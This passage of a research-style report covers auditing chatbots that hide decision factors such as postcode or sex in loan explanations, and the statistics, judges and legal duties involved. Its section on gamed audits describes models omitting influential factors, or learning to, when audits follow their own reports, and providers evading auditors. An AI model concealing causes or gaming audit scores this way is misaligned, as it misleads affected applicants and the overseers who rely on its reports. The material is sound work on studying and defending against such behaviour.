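If the two requests had the same effect, a value this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rise is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.15 ± 0.067

The request therefore increases concealment by between 8 and 22 points, if the sorting is accurate.

With fewer cases, the version of the test can change the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with eight differing pairs, seven in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. They recommend the mid-p version because the exact test misses too many real effects. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate stayed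 below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried.

The auditor should work out how many flipped cases she needs before she starts. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* presents a formula by Miettinen for comparing two medical tests on the same patients. Without the term for how common the disease is, it becomes:

n = [1.96ψ + 0.84√(ψ² − Δ²(3 + ψ)/4)]² / (ψΔ²)

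Here Δ is the rise she wants to detect and ψ is the share of cases in which the two answers differ. The constants correspond to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If ψ is 30%, as in the example, she needs 52 flipped cases to detect a rise of 20 points, 229 for 10 points and 936 for 5 points. Flipped cases are scarce, so she needs many more files than that. Finding 229 flipped cases takes about 5,700 files if 4% of refusals depend on the postcode, and almost 23,000 if only 1% do.

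Suppose that, when asked directly, the chatbot confirms the postcode's influence in 126 of the 180 cases where it had concealed it on request, and denies it in the other 54. Suppose it also says yes for 10% of the refusals that didn't depend on the postcode. A yes would then be evidence that the postcode mattered, and an applicant who asked about the postcode would learn the truth in 70% of the cases where it had been concealed.

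### Edits that change too much or too little

A bad edit can flip the decision for a reason unrelated to the postcode. If the auditor changes the postcode but leaves the old town in the address, the model might respond to the contradiction. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural text can make a language model refuse to answer, and that text written by another model may contain patterns that influence the result. In samples of 50 edited questions, Matton and colleagues found errors in 6% of the edits for BBQ and 10% for MedQA. Most of the faulty edits either missed a mention of the concept or changed something else as well.

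Published work offers partial remedies. Matton and colleagues manually checked the edits behind every individual question they discussed, and an auditor can do the same for 240 files. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for a model to remove identity cues from conversations while keeping every fact relevant to the task and not mentioning what it removed. A fresh copy of the tested model then answers the rewritten conversation. The auditor can also make a placebo edit by replacing one penalised postcode with another. If that reverses many refusals, the editing itself is affecting the decisions.

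The opposite problem is an edit that leaves clues behind. If an application also names a school, an employer and a local landlord, the model could still work out where the applicant lives. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) shows how hard such clues can be to remove. The researchers tried to hide which move an explanation described, but in 60 explanations, three kinds of masking left detectable clues in 57% of cases. The strictest masking removed everything the detector looked for, but the paper acknowledges that a description of the strategy could still narrow down the move.

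Replacing a value is usually safer than deleting it. The model may infer a deleted postcode from the rest of the file, but if the auditor supplies a new one, the model may use that instead. Matton and colleagues suspect that such inference affected their medical results. Deleting the statement that a patient was anorexic barely changed any model's answers, perhaps because the text still said that she refused meals and insisted she was overweight. They suggest that future work edit related concepts together.

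For the auditor, that would mean changing the school and landlord along with the postcode. She would then be testing the influence of the whole neighbourhood, and an explanation that cited the school would have disclosed part of that influence. If her edit leaves some clues to the neighbourhood in place, she will mostly miss real cases, whereas a careless edit can create false ones. If she has to choose, she should prefer an edit that changes too little. But she shouldn't then treat a low number of flipped cases as proof that the neighbourhood is harmless.

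### Causes that work together

An audit that changes one factor at a time can miss a cause. Susan, the college applicant from an earlier section, had passed the exam, so either high grades or a rich hometown was enough for admission, and she had both. An auditor who changed only her grades, then only her hometown, would see the same decision each time and conclude that neither mattered, although changing both reverses the decision.

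The same could happen at the bank. If the model refuses anyone who has either a penalised postcode or high credit use, the auditor will find no flipped cases among applicants with both. She would find them among applicants with low credit use, so she should include a wide range of files. She can also change factors in pairs, but 20 factors make 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own edits and repeated runs. No published remedy covers interactions in general.

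A postcode can also matter only in combination with another factor, such as a large loan. Changing either the postcode or the loan amount then flips the decision. An explanation that cites only the loan amount is true, but it is still a silent omission of the postcode.

### Mistakes by the judge

Sorting hundreds of explanations by hand is slow, so the auditor will probably use a language model as a judge. The result can depend on the judge's criteria for disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The methods classified the reasoning as faithful in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases.

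The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A method that began by searching for telltale phrases classed 97.3% of these cases as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason, classed only 53.9% as faithful. In 883 of the 885 cases on which they disagreed, the first method classed the case as faithful and Claude did not. One of the 12 models ranked first with the first method and seventh with Claude. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several judges. The auditor should also publish the exact instructions given to the judges.

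If people label a sample of the answers, she can correct for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of concealing answers (its sensitivity) and 80% of open ones (its specificity). The judged rate of 75% becomes (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 79%, and the control's 60% becomes 57%, so the estimated rise grows from 15 points to 21. The confidence interval must also account for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues provide a method that does this for a single rate.

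But this calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both requests, which may be wrong. Nearly all of the open answers under the control request state the postcode. Under the request to omit it, most open answers disclose an omission only indirectly, which is harder to recognise. If the judge identified only 40% of the open answers in that group, the true concealment rate would be 50%. The audit would then have reported that the request increased concealment when it had actually reduced it.

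Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of such a reversal when comparing two language models on biology questions. Applying one set of figures for the judge's accuracy to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before using the same figures for both. By the same reasoning, the auditor should have people label a sample of answers to each type of request.

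### Testing the audit itself

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on edited inputs are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because language models give different answers on different runs and react to trivial changes in wording. This is a strong objection to a test that runs each file once. Repeated runs, matched wordings and the control request address much of it, but only if the auditor's statistics don't treat several answers about one application as independent cases.

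*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) dealt with a similar problem with paraphrased questions. It estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, and an auditor can resample whole applications in the same way. The paper also describes checks that would help validate an audit, such as a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. To run one, the auditor would send the control request twice and compare the two sets of answers.

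The auditor could also test the audit on two chatbots set up to behave in known ways. One would penalise certain postcodes and hide this on request. The other would penalise the same postcodes but always say when it has left a cause out. The audit should find a rise in concealment only for the first. Arcuschin and colleagues' test with planted biases is a precedent for part of this check.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the request is harmless. The auditor should decide in advance how large a rise in concealment she would tolerate, say 5 percentage points, and conclude that the request is harmless only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If concealment hadn't risen in the example, but 72 answers had differed between the two requests, the interval would have run from −7 to +7 points. Because that interval extends above 5 points, even 240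 flipped cases would have been too few to show that the request does no harm.

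## Can the audited party game the audit?

The audit in the previous section works only if the auditor chooses for herself which factors to test and the bank's chatbot answers her as it answers customers. But an auditor with many factors to cover may rely on the chatbot's own explanations to choose what to check, and a bank that recognises her can give her better answers than its customers get.

### Why checking the stated reasons rewards silence

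Testing one factor takes several edits, so an auditor with 20 factors and a small budget can't test them all. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* shows that the obvious choice, testing the factors the chatbot calls important, gives the chatbot or the company that trains it a reason to leave factors out of the explanation.

The paper treats the audit as a game. After answering a question, the model gives each factor j a reported importance p_j between 0 and 1. The auditor picks some factors to test. For each one, she makes n edits that replace the factor and records its measured influence, D_j, which is the share of edits that change the answer. This is an estimate of the true influence, Δ_j, the probability that a random edit changes the answer. The model loses (p_j − D_j)² points for each tested factor and nothing for the others. Its average loss on a tested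 factor is:

(p_j − Δ_j)² + Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second comes from the small number of edits and applies to a truthful model too. If a factor's influence is 0.5 and the auditor makes three edits, she can only measure 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 always differs from her measurement. The average loss is 0.25/3, or 0.083.

If the model's report doesn't affect which factors she tests, the model can't avoid this second term, and its best strategy is to report truthfully. If she mainly tests the factors the model reports, it can avoid the loss by reporting fewer.

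### Two factors and one test

Suppose postcode and credit use each have an influence of 0.5, and the auditor can test only one of them, using three edits. She could choose between them with probability proportional to their reported importance, or toss a coin. She could also toss a coin in a fixed share of audits and use the report in the rest. The table shows the model's average loss.

| Model's report | Choice follows the report | Coin toss | Coin in 10% of audits | Coin in 25% of audits |
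|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Credit use at 0.5, postcode at 0 | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Both factors at 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.083 |

If a coin toss decides which factor the auditor tests, a model whose report claims nothing loses 0.25 for the false report and 0.083 for the noise, whichever factor comes up. If the auditor chooses the factor based on the report, the model loses nothing, because there is no claim to test.

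A real auditor is unlikely to accept a blank explanation, but the same rule can reward a more ordinary omission. Suppose every edit to credit use changes the decision, while edits to the postcode change it half the time. If the model reports both truthfully, the auditor tests the postcode a third of the time, and the model's average loss is 0.028. If it reports only credit use, she always tests credit use and finds the report exactly right, so the model loses nothing. If she chose between the two by coin toss instead, the model's average loss would be 0.167 for leaving out the postcode and 0.042 for reporting both truthfully.

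A user's request can have the same effect. If a loan officer asks for an explanation that leaves out the postcode, the postcode's reported importance drops to zero, and an auditor who follows the explanation will never test it. The audit in the previous section avoids this problem because the auditor starts from the postcode and only then looks at the explanation.

In the table, the auditor has to use the coin in more than 25% of audits before a truthful model is penalized less than a completely silent one. More edits lower this threshold because they reduce the noise that adds to a truthful model's penalty. With ten edits per factor, the threshold would be about 9%.

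### What an ideal strategist and real models did

The researchers first calculated what a perfectly strategic agent would report. They used measurements from five language models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 problems from each of four question sets, with three edits per factor. When tests followed the report, the agent reported 36.9% of factors as zero and the other 63.1% truthfully.

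That makes the agent sound more honest than it was. In a second version, the auditor paid a bonus for each reported factor she checked, to discourage silence. The agent then exaggerated 63.1% of factors, typically reporting an importance of about 0.39 for factors that had none. The matching percentages suggest that the "truthful" reports in the first version were all zeros for factors that had no influence, which would mean the agent had suppressed every factor that mattered.

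When the tests ignored the report, the agent was truthful about every factor. Assigning 10% of the budget regardless of the report brought truthful reporting to about 98%, and the result was the same with two other scoring formulas. A 10% share wouldn't be enough in the two-factor example above. It was probably enough in the experiment because many factors changed the answer in every edit or in none. The agent loses nothing by being truthful about such factors, so even a small risk of a test makes silence the worse choice. The paper's proof compares the truth only with complete silence, so its evidence against partial omissions comes from the simulated agent.

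The real models chose from a menu of reports, including a truthful one, one that rated every factor at zero and one that exaggerated everything. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, they overwhelmingly chose the all-zero report if tests followed the report and the truthful one if they didn't. This result reveals little, since the prompt told them to pick the highest number shown. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. In a repeated game with feedback on their scores, the models left out more of the factors that mattered when tests followed the report. The researchers treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. So current models don't seem to work out the best strategy reliably on their own, but training that rewards good audit scores could teach it to them.

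Tests that follow the model's report can also miss an omission that nobody planned. In one example from the previous section, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether Helen or John was good at maths. Edits showed that the answer depended on gender, qualifications and the wording of the question. The model rated the importance of gender and qualifications at 0, and rated two factors that had no effect at 1.0 and 0.7. An auditor who followed this report would have spent most of her budget testing those two factors and never tested gender.

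### When the provider recognises the audit

Choosing factors independently doesn't help if the provider changes its answers for the auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that auditors currently have to announce an audit in advance, and that even without an announcement, a platform can recognise auditors by their use of a research interface, their internet addresses or the pattern of their queries.

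*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* recounts a case that Reuters uncovered. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was. Reuters (2025) reported that Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other markets. Meta told reporters that the removals were part of genuine enforcement, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

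Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who tries to catch such behaviour by checking whether a provider's answers are plausible as well as fair. She judges plausibility by how she expects an honest model to behave, based for instance on a public dataset with correct answers. The researchers prove that a provider that knows her expectations can always pass both checks. At least one set of answers must be both fair and plausible, because otherwise she could condemn the provider without an audit, and the provider can simply give her that set. For the same reason, a provider that knew FRAUD-Detect's threshold could stay below it.

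For example, suppose the auditor has 100 loan files, half of them from women, and knows which applicants would have repaid. She expects an honest model to get at least 85 right. The bank's model gets 88 right, but it approves 30 men and only 20 women, so the bank has to approve ten more women to look fair. Four of the 30 women the model refused would have repaid. If the bank knows who they are, it can approve those four and six other women, and pass the audit with 86 right answers. If it has to pick ten women at random, it will get about 81 right on average, which gives the auditor reason to be suspicious.

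### What private knowledge can catch

The auditor should therefore keep her labelled cases secret. This helps, but how much it helps depends on the labels. If the correct answers are already equal between the groups, the provider can make its answers fair without making them less plausible, and according to the theory she has no chance of detecting the manipulation. Her chances are best when the correct answers differ greatly between the groups and she tolerates few errors.

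A lender that had honestly decided to approve ten more women would also get about 81 answers right in the example, and the auditor would accuse it of cheating. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an honest model always meets the auditor's expectations. For loans, the right labels may also not exist, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

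The experiments used celebrity photographs and US census records on employment. To manipulate the audit, the researchers applied ordinary methods for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor saw. Providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. A larger audit prevented this only when the task was easy, such as judging whether someone in a photo was smiling. On the harder tasks, unmanipulated models make so many mistakes that the auditor has to tolerate them, and the provider could still hide some unfairness among those mistakes after 5,000 queries.

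An auditor without such knowledge has even less information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a provider that answers a query about one person with its model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite decision. They trained detectors to spot this and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With yes-or-no answers alone, the score stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing two of its internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05. The detectors were still far from reliable, although a provider would find it harder to fake a model's internal workings than a yes-or-no answer.

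Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access to the models' internal layers and the most training data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. A general lie detector may therefore miss a chatbot's false denial that the postcode mattered.

### Checking the audit interface against a second source

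A bank could connect the auditor to a copy of its chatbot that always names the postcode when it affects a decision. The copy would pass her audit, even though no customer uses it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that she can't detect this kind of substitution from the audit interface alone, as long as the false answers pass the fairness test. The paper proposes comparing the interface with a second source that reflects what ordinary users get. Such comparisons have revealed discrepancies between TikTok's official research interface and its public one, though a discrepancy can also come from a technical fault.

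If the two sources should match exactly, one contradiction shows that something is wrong. Usually they match only approximately. For instance, a company's audit interface might record gender while its public job application form asks only for a name, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. Suppose her method is wrong 6% of the time. An honest company would produce about six mismatches in 100 comparisons. A company that falsified 20% of its answers would produce about 24, since 0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.236. She can use a standard statistical test to check whether the count is too high for her method's errors to explain.

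The auditor has to measure her method's error rate without the provider's help. If the provider persuaded her that the method was wrong 24% of the time, 24 mismatches would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this kind of influence can always make the test useless, and they recommend outside sources such as a national census.

The researchers tested the approach on the Adult data, using first names to guess gender with 94.2% accuracy. The simulated provider changed the answers for 32% of the women its real model had rated negatively, which was enough to pass the fairness test. With 750 queries, cross-checking 127 gave the auditor a 70% chance of catching the manipulation, and cross-checking about 340 made detection practically certain. These numbers are rough, since the paper's own formula gives a much higher chance of detection with 127 checks. Cross-checks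 use up queries that the auditor needs for measuring fairness. With enough of them to make detection practically certain, the paper gives a 57% margin of error for the fairness measurement, so the auditor would know that the provider had lied but have little idea how unfair its model was.

For a chatbot, the second source could be conversations donated by real applicants, or sessions in which the auditor poses as a customer. Nobody seems to have tried this for explanations. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor would have to compare how often the postcode comes up in similar cases from each source, rather than look for identical wording.

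### Hiding which answers count

The provider can't adjust its answers precisely if it doesn't know which ones the auditor will use. In the protocol from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the provider first records its model's answers for a large set of cases and commits to them. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries she reads. Her selection includes some "canaries", cases whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider has changed m of the n answers, and each of her k canaries goes unrecognised with probability q, her chance of catching a false answer is:

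1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The researchers calculated how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of a racial gap of 0.164 in the ProPublica data. It would have to change 39 answers (2.8%) in an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, and 156 (5.6%) when the auditor hides her selection among 2,778 cases. Hiding the selection raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries, and from 11% to 21% with five. The method does much worse for small groups. On a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, even 50 canaries gave a 3% chance of detection.

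These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. It changes 156 answers, enough to remove the entire gap, because a random selection might look less fair than the whole set. If it were willing to fail the audit about half the time, it would need to change only 78 answers, again 2.8% of the total, and the canaries would catch it no more often than in an ordinary audit. When the selection is hidden, the provider must therefore either give more false answers or accept a substantial risk of failing.

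### Doctored samples

A provider that supplies the records itself can submit a doctored sample, as in the simulation by Lafargue and colleagues described earlier. The table shows the highest disparate impact ratio that got past all seven statistical tests on the six datasets other than Adult. A ratio of 0.8 counts as a pass.

| What the model predicts | True ratio | Best undetected sample, 10% of records | Best undetected sample, 20% of records |
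|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |

In every case, doubling the sample reduced how much the provider could hide. The tests easily caught methods that altered people's individual characteristics. The methods that best avoided detection either changed how often real records were selected or replaced some records with copies of other real ones, so every person in the sample looked normal. Different tests caught different methods, so a supervisor should use several.

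Lafargue and colleagues let the provider draw 100 samples at each setting and assumed it knew which tests the supervisor would run. But repeated draws don't always make up for a poor method. When they tried an older way of biasing samples on the Adult data, only five of 10,000 passed all seven tests.

The supervisor could calculate the true ratio from the full records, so the tests would mainly help her prove that the provider had submitted a misleading sample. Lafargue and colleagues suggest that an auditor without the full records should at least be able to request more samples.

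Most of these defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers a platform that colludes with an auditor, who could report false results even if all the model's answers were genuine. Its method has auditors report over many rounds and checks each new report against the same auditor's earlier ones. It doesn't compare auditors with each other, so it doesn't penalise an honest auditor whose results are unusual.

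## Which reasons does the law require, whatever explanation was requested?

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must by law explain many of their refusals, so an applicant who suspects that a bank is hiding something doesn't have to wait for an audit. Lawmakers didn't write these rules with steerable chatbots in mind, and it isn't always clear whether a true but selective explanation satisfies the rules.

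### American lenders owe the principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and marital status. Regulation B implements the Act and covers both business and personal credit. A lender that refuses an application must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling her that she missed the qualifying score or failed to meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

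The official commentary on the regulation, which Barocas and colleagues quote, adds that lenders must disclose the "actual reasons" and may not leave out any principal reason. A selective explanation can therefore lawfully omit only minor reasons. If the imaginary bank refused a woman mainly because of her sex, a letter that mentioned only her credit use would break this rule, even if her credit use also counted against her.

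Refusing her because of her sex is illegal, so a lender that gave this reason in its letter would be admitting that it broke the law. A lender that knowingly discriminates therefore has a strong reason to break the duty to give reasons as well. That duty is probably better at exposing factors such as a postcode, which a lender can name without admitting to anything illegal.

### Two approved methods can give different reasons

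Neither the Act nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. For decisions based on a score, the commentary describes two acceptable methods of identifying the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. It then reports the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

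The applicant at the imaginary bank scored −10 and needed zero. Suppose most people who barely passed also live in penalised postcodes, which is partly why they were close to failing. The table shows how many points she loses under each method.

| Factor | Her loss compared with all applicants | Average loss of those who just passed | Her loss compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
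| Postcode | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Credit use | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Loan size | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Income | 4 | 2 | 2 |

One method ranks her postcode first and the other ranks it last. A bank that used the second method and gave three reasons would leave out her postcode, even though she would have got the loan with an average one. The choice of comparison group has the same effect here as on SHAP scores.

Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method tests what would have changed the decision, and that it isn't clear whether lenders use either one. Under the commentary, lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results, and they don't have to commit to a method before seeing the results. It is unsettled whether a lender could lawfully switch methods between applicants to avoid citing an awkward factor.

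The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone. The commentary allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so a lender could presumably just write "postcode". As the experiment with women's colleges suggested, many readers wouldn't connect such a word with a protected attribute.

### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to identify them easily. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that a lender could use the checklist of common reasons on the regulation's sample forms only if the reason it ticked was specific and was one of the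 principal reasons for its decision.

The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty. Appendix C of the regulation does provide that "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, but ticking a box that doesn't describe the real reason hardly seems like proper use.

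The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it said that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It did not object specifically to either circular, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

As of December 2026, the bureau doesn't appear to have reinstated them. However, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported in July that the bureau said machine-learning models don't relieve lenders of their disclosure duties. That is close to the position in the 2022 circular.

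The circulars only interpreted the law, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty to give the principal reasons. Applicants can still sue, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice on using all 67 withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). But a lender that ignores the circulars now faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau.

A more recent change affects what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer referred to disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. Two organisations sued over the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports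 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. If the change stands, an applicant may learn that her postcode led to her rejection and still find it hard to bring a claim.

Some states are going further than the federal rules. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them a loan (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would make it harder to hide that a model used the customer's sex, but a list of data doesn't show which items mattered.

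### Employers can lose by giving a false reason

American employers usually don't owe rejected candidates an explanation. One exception is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires employers to notify people they reject because of a credit report. If a candidate sues for discrimination and has enough initial evidence, the employer also has to offer a lawful reason for its decision. The candidate can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one.

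The leading case is *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2000. A manufacturer had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager had made insulting remarks about his age. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he hadn't separately proved that age was the motive.

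The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Reeves. It held that a jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer that the employer is hiding discrimination. The jury doesn't have to infer this, and sometimes it can't, for instance if the evidence clearly shows that the employer lied to hide a lawful motive.

Appeals courts also treat an employer's shifting reasons as evidence of pretext. An honest employer that uses a chatbot could therefore appear to be changing its story, since the chatbot's explanation may mention a candidate's experience in one conversation and her qualifications in the next. It is unclear how much weight courts will give to such random variation.

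A true but incomplete reason is harder to attack as a pretext than a false one, but it doesn't protect the employer if other evidence reveals discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a candidate can win by showing that her sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she can't get damages, but the decision was still unlawful. It is hard for her to show that sex was a factor when the explanation leaves it out, because she has to find the evidence elsewhere.

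### Europeans can ask how a decision was actually made

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The main ruling on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the information she received showed that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything further.

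The Austrian court's expert thought she needed much more, including the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), her value for each one, and the formula. The expert thought she also needed a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice required less than this. The firm had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it had used. It didn't have to disclose the whole algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not have been an adequate explanation. The Court also ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decision, much as the bureau had in its 2022 circular.

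On this reading, a lender whose model uses sex must say so when an applicant asks how it made the decision. But the judgment leaves some room for omission, because the Court suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a kind of counterfactual, the form of explanation that most easily leaves out a protected attribute.

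The better reading is probably that such an explanation must cover all the personal data that mattered to the decision. The Court stressed that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to contest it, and they can't contest the use of a factor they don't know about. But it didn't rule on an explanation that gives only one convenient counterfactual, so national courts may differ.

The Court also didn't adopt the expert's proposal for letting the woman check the explanation herself, but someone outside the company can at least examine what it wants to withhold. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. Austria's general exception for trade secrets was therefore invalid.

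Proxies remain a problem, because the Court's test concerns the data a company used. A bank whose model uses postcodes but not race could meet the test by disclosing the postcode. It is unclear whether the bank would also have to explain that postcodes carry information about race.

### Article 86 covers decisions that people make with AI

The GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer makes the final decision. The Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, but the ruling doesn't help applicants when the officer exercises real judgment.

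The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include checking people's creditworthiness and selecting job candidates.

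Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this makes its added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but it can still be useful. It is probably useful mainly for decisions with real human involvement. However, "main elements", like "principal reasons", is not defined in the article, so lenders have some discretion over what to include.

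It is also uncertain whether people can use the Article 86 right yet. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list it as an exception, so it still formally applies from 2 August 2026.

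But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, which would leave Article 86 without practical effect for 16 months. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to Annex III and that lawmakers chose not to postpone it. Both arguments are plausible, and the amendment doesn't settle the matter.

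### One omission, two requests

The table compares the four regimes.

| Law | Who can get an explanation | What it must contain | Is a true but selective account enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | Refused credit applicants | The specific principal reasons | Only if it includes every principal reason |
| Title VII (US employment) | Nobody automatically | No fixed content | It breaks no duty to explain, but it is no defence to discrimination |
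| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | People who ask about a significant, fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data the company used | Probably not, if it hides the use of sex |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | People adversely affected by a decision based on high-risk AI | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

Suppose sex was one of the main causes of a refusal, and a loan officer tells the lender's chatbot not to mention it. If the chatbot's answer serves as the statement of reasons, the lender has broken Regulation B, because sex is still a principal reason despite the officer's instruction. If the lender has also sent a letter giving all the principal reasons, it has met its duty to state them, though the chatbot's answer could still count as a deceptive practice under other consumer laws.

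The EU's GDPR doesn't allow a lender to withhold information because the loan officer wants to avoid the subject. Where Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies, the lender would struggle to argue that a main cause of the decision wasn't one of its main elements.

The instruction could also become important evidence. American courts disagree about how far to apply the employment law approach to credit cases, but an instruction to leave sex out of the explanation would suggest that someone at the lender knew it had played a part in the decision. The applicant would first have to obtain the instruction. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, but it isn't clear that this includes instructions to a chatbot. If the company had used the chatbot to reject a job candidate, a recruiter's instruction to hide the role of her sex would be similarly damaging under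 Title VII.

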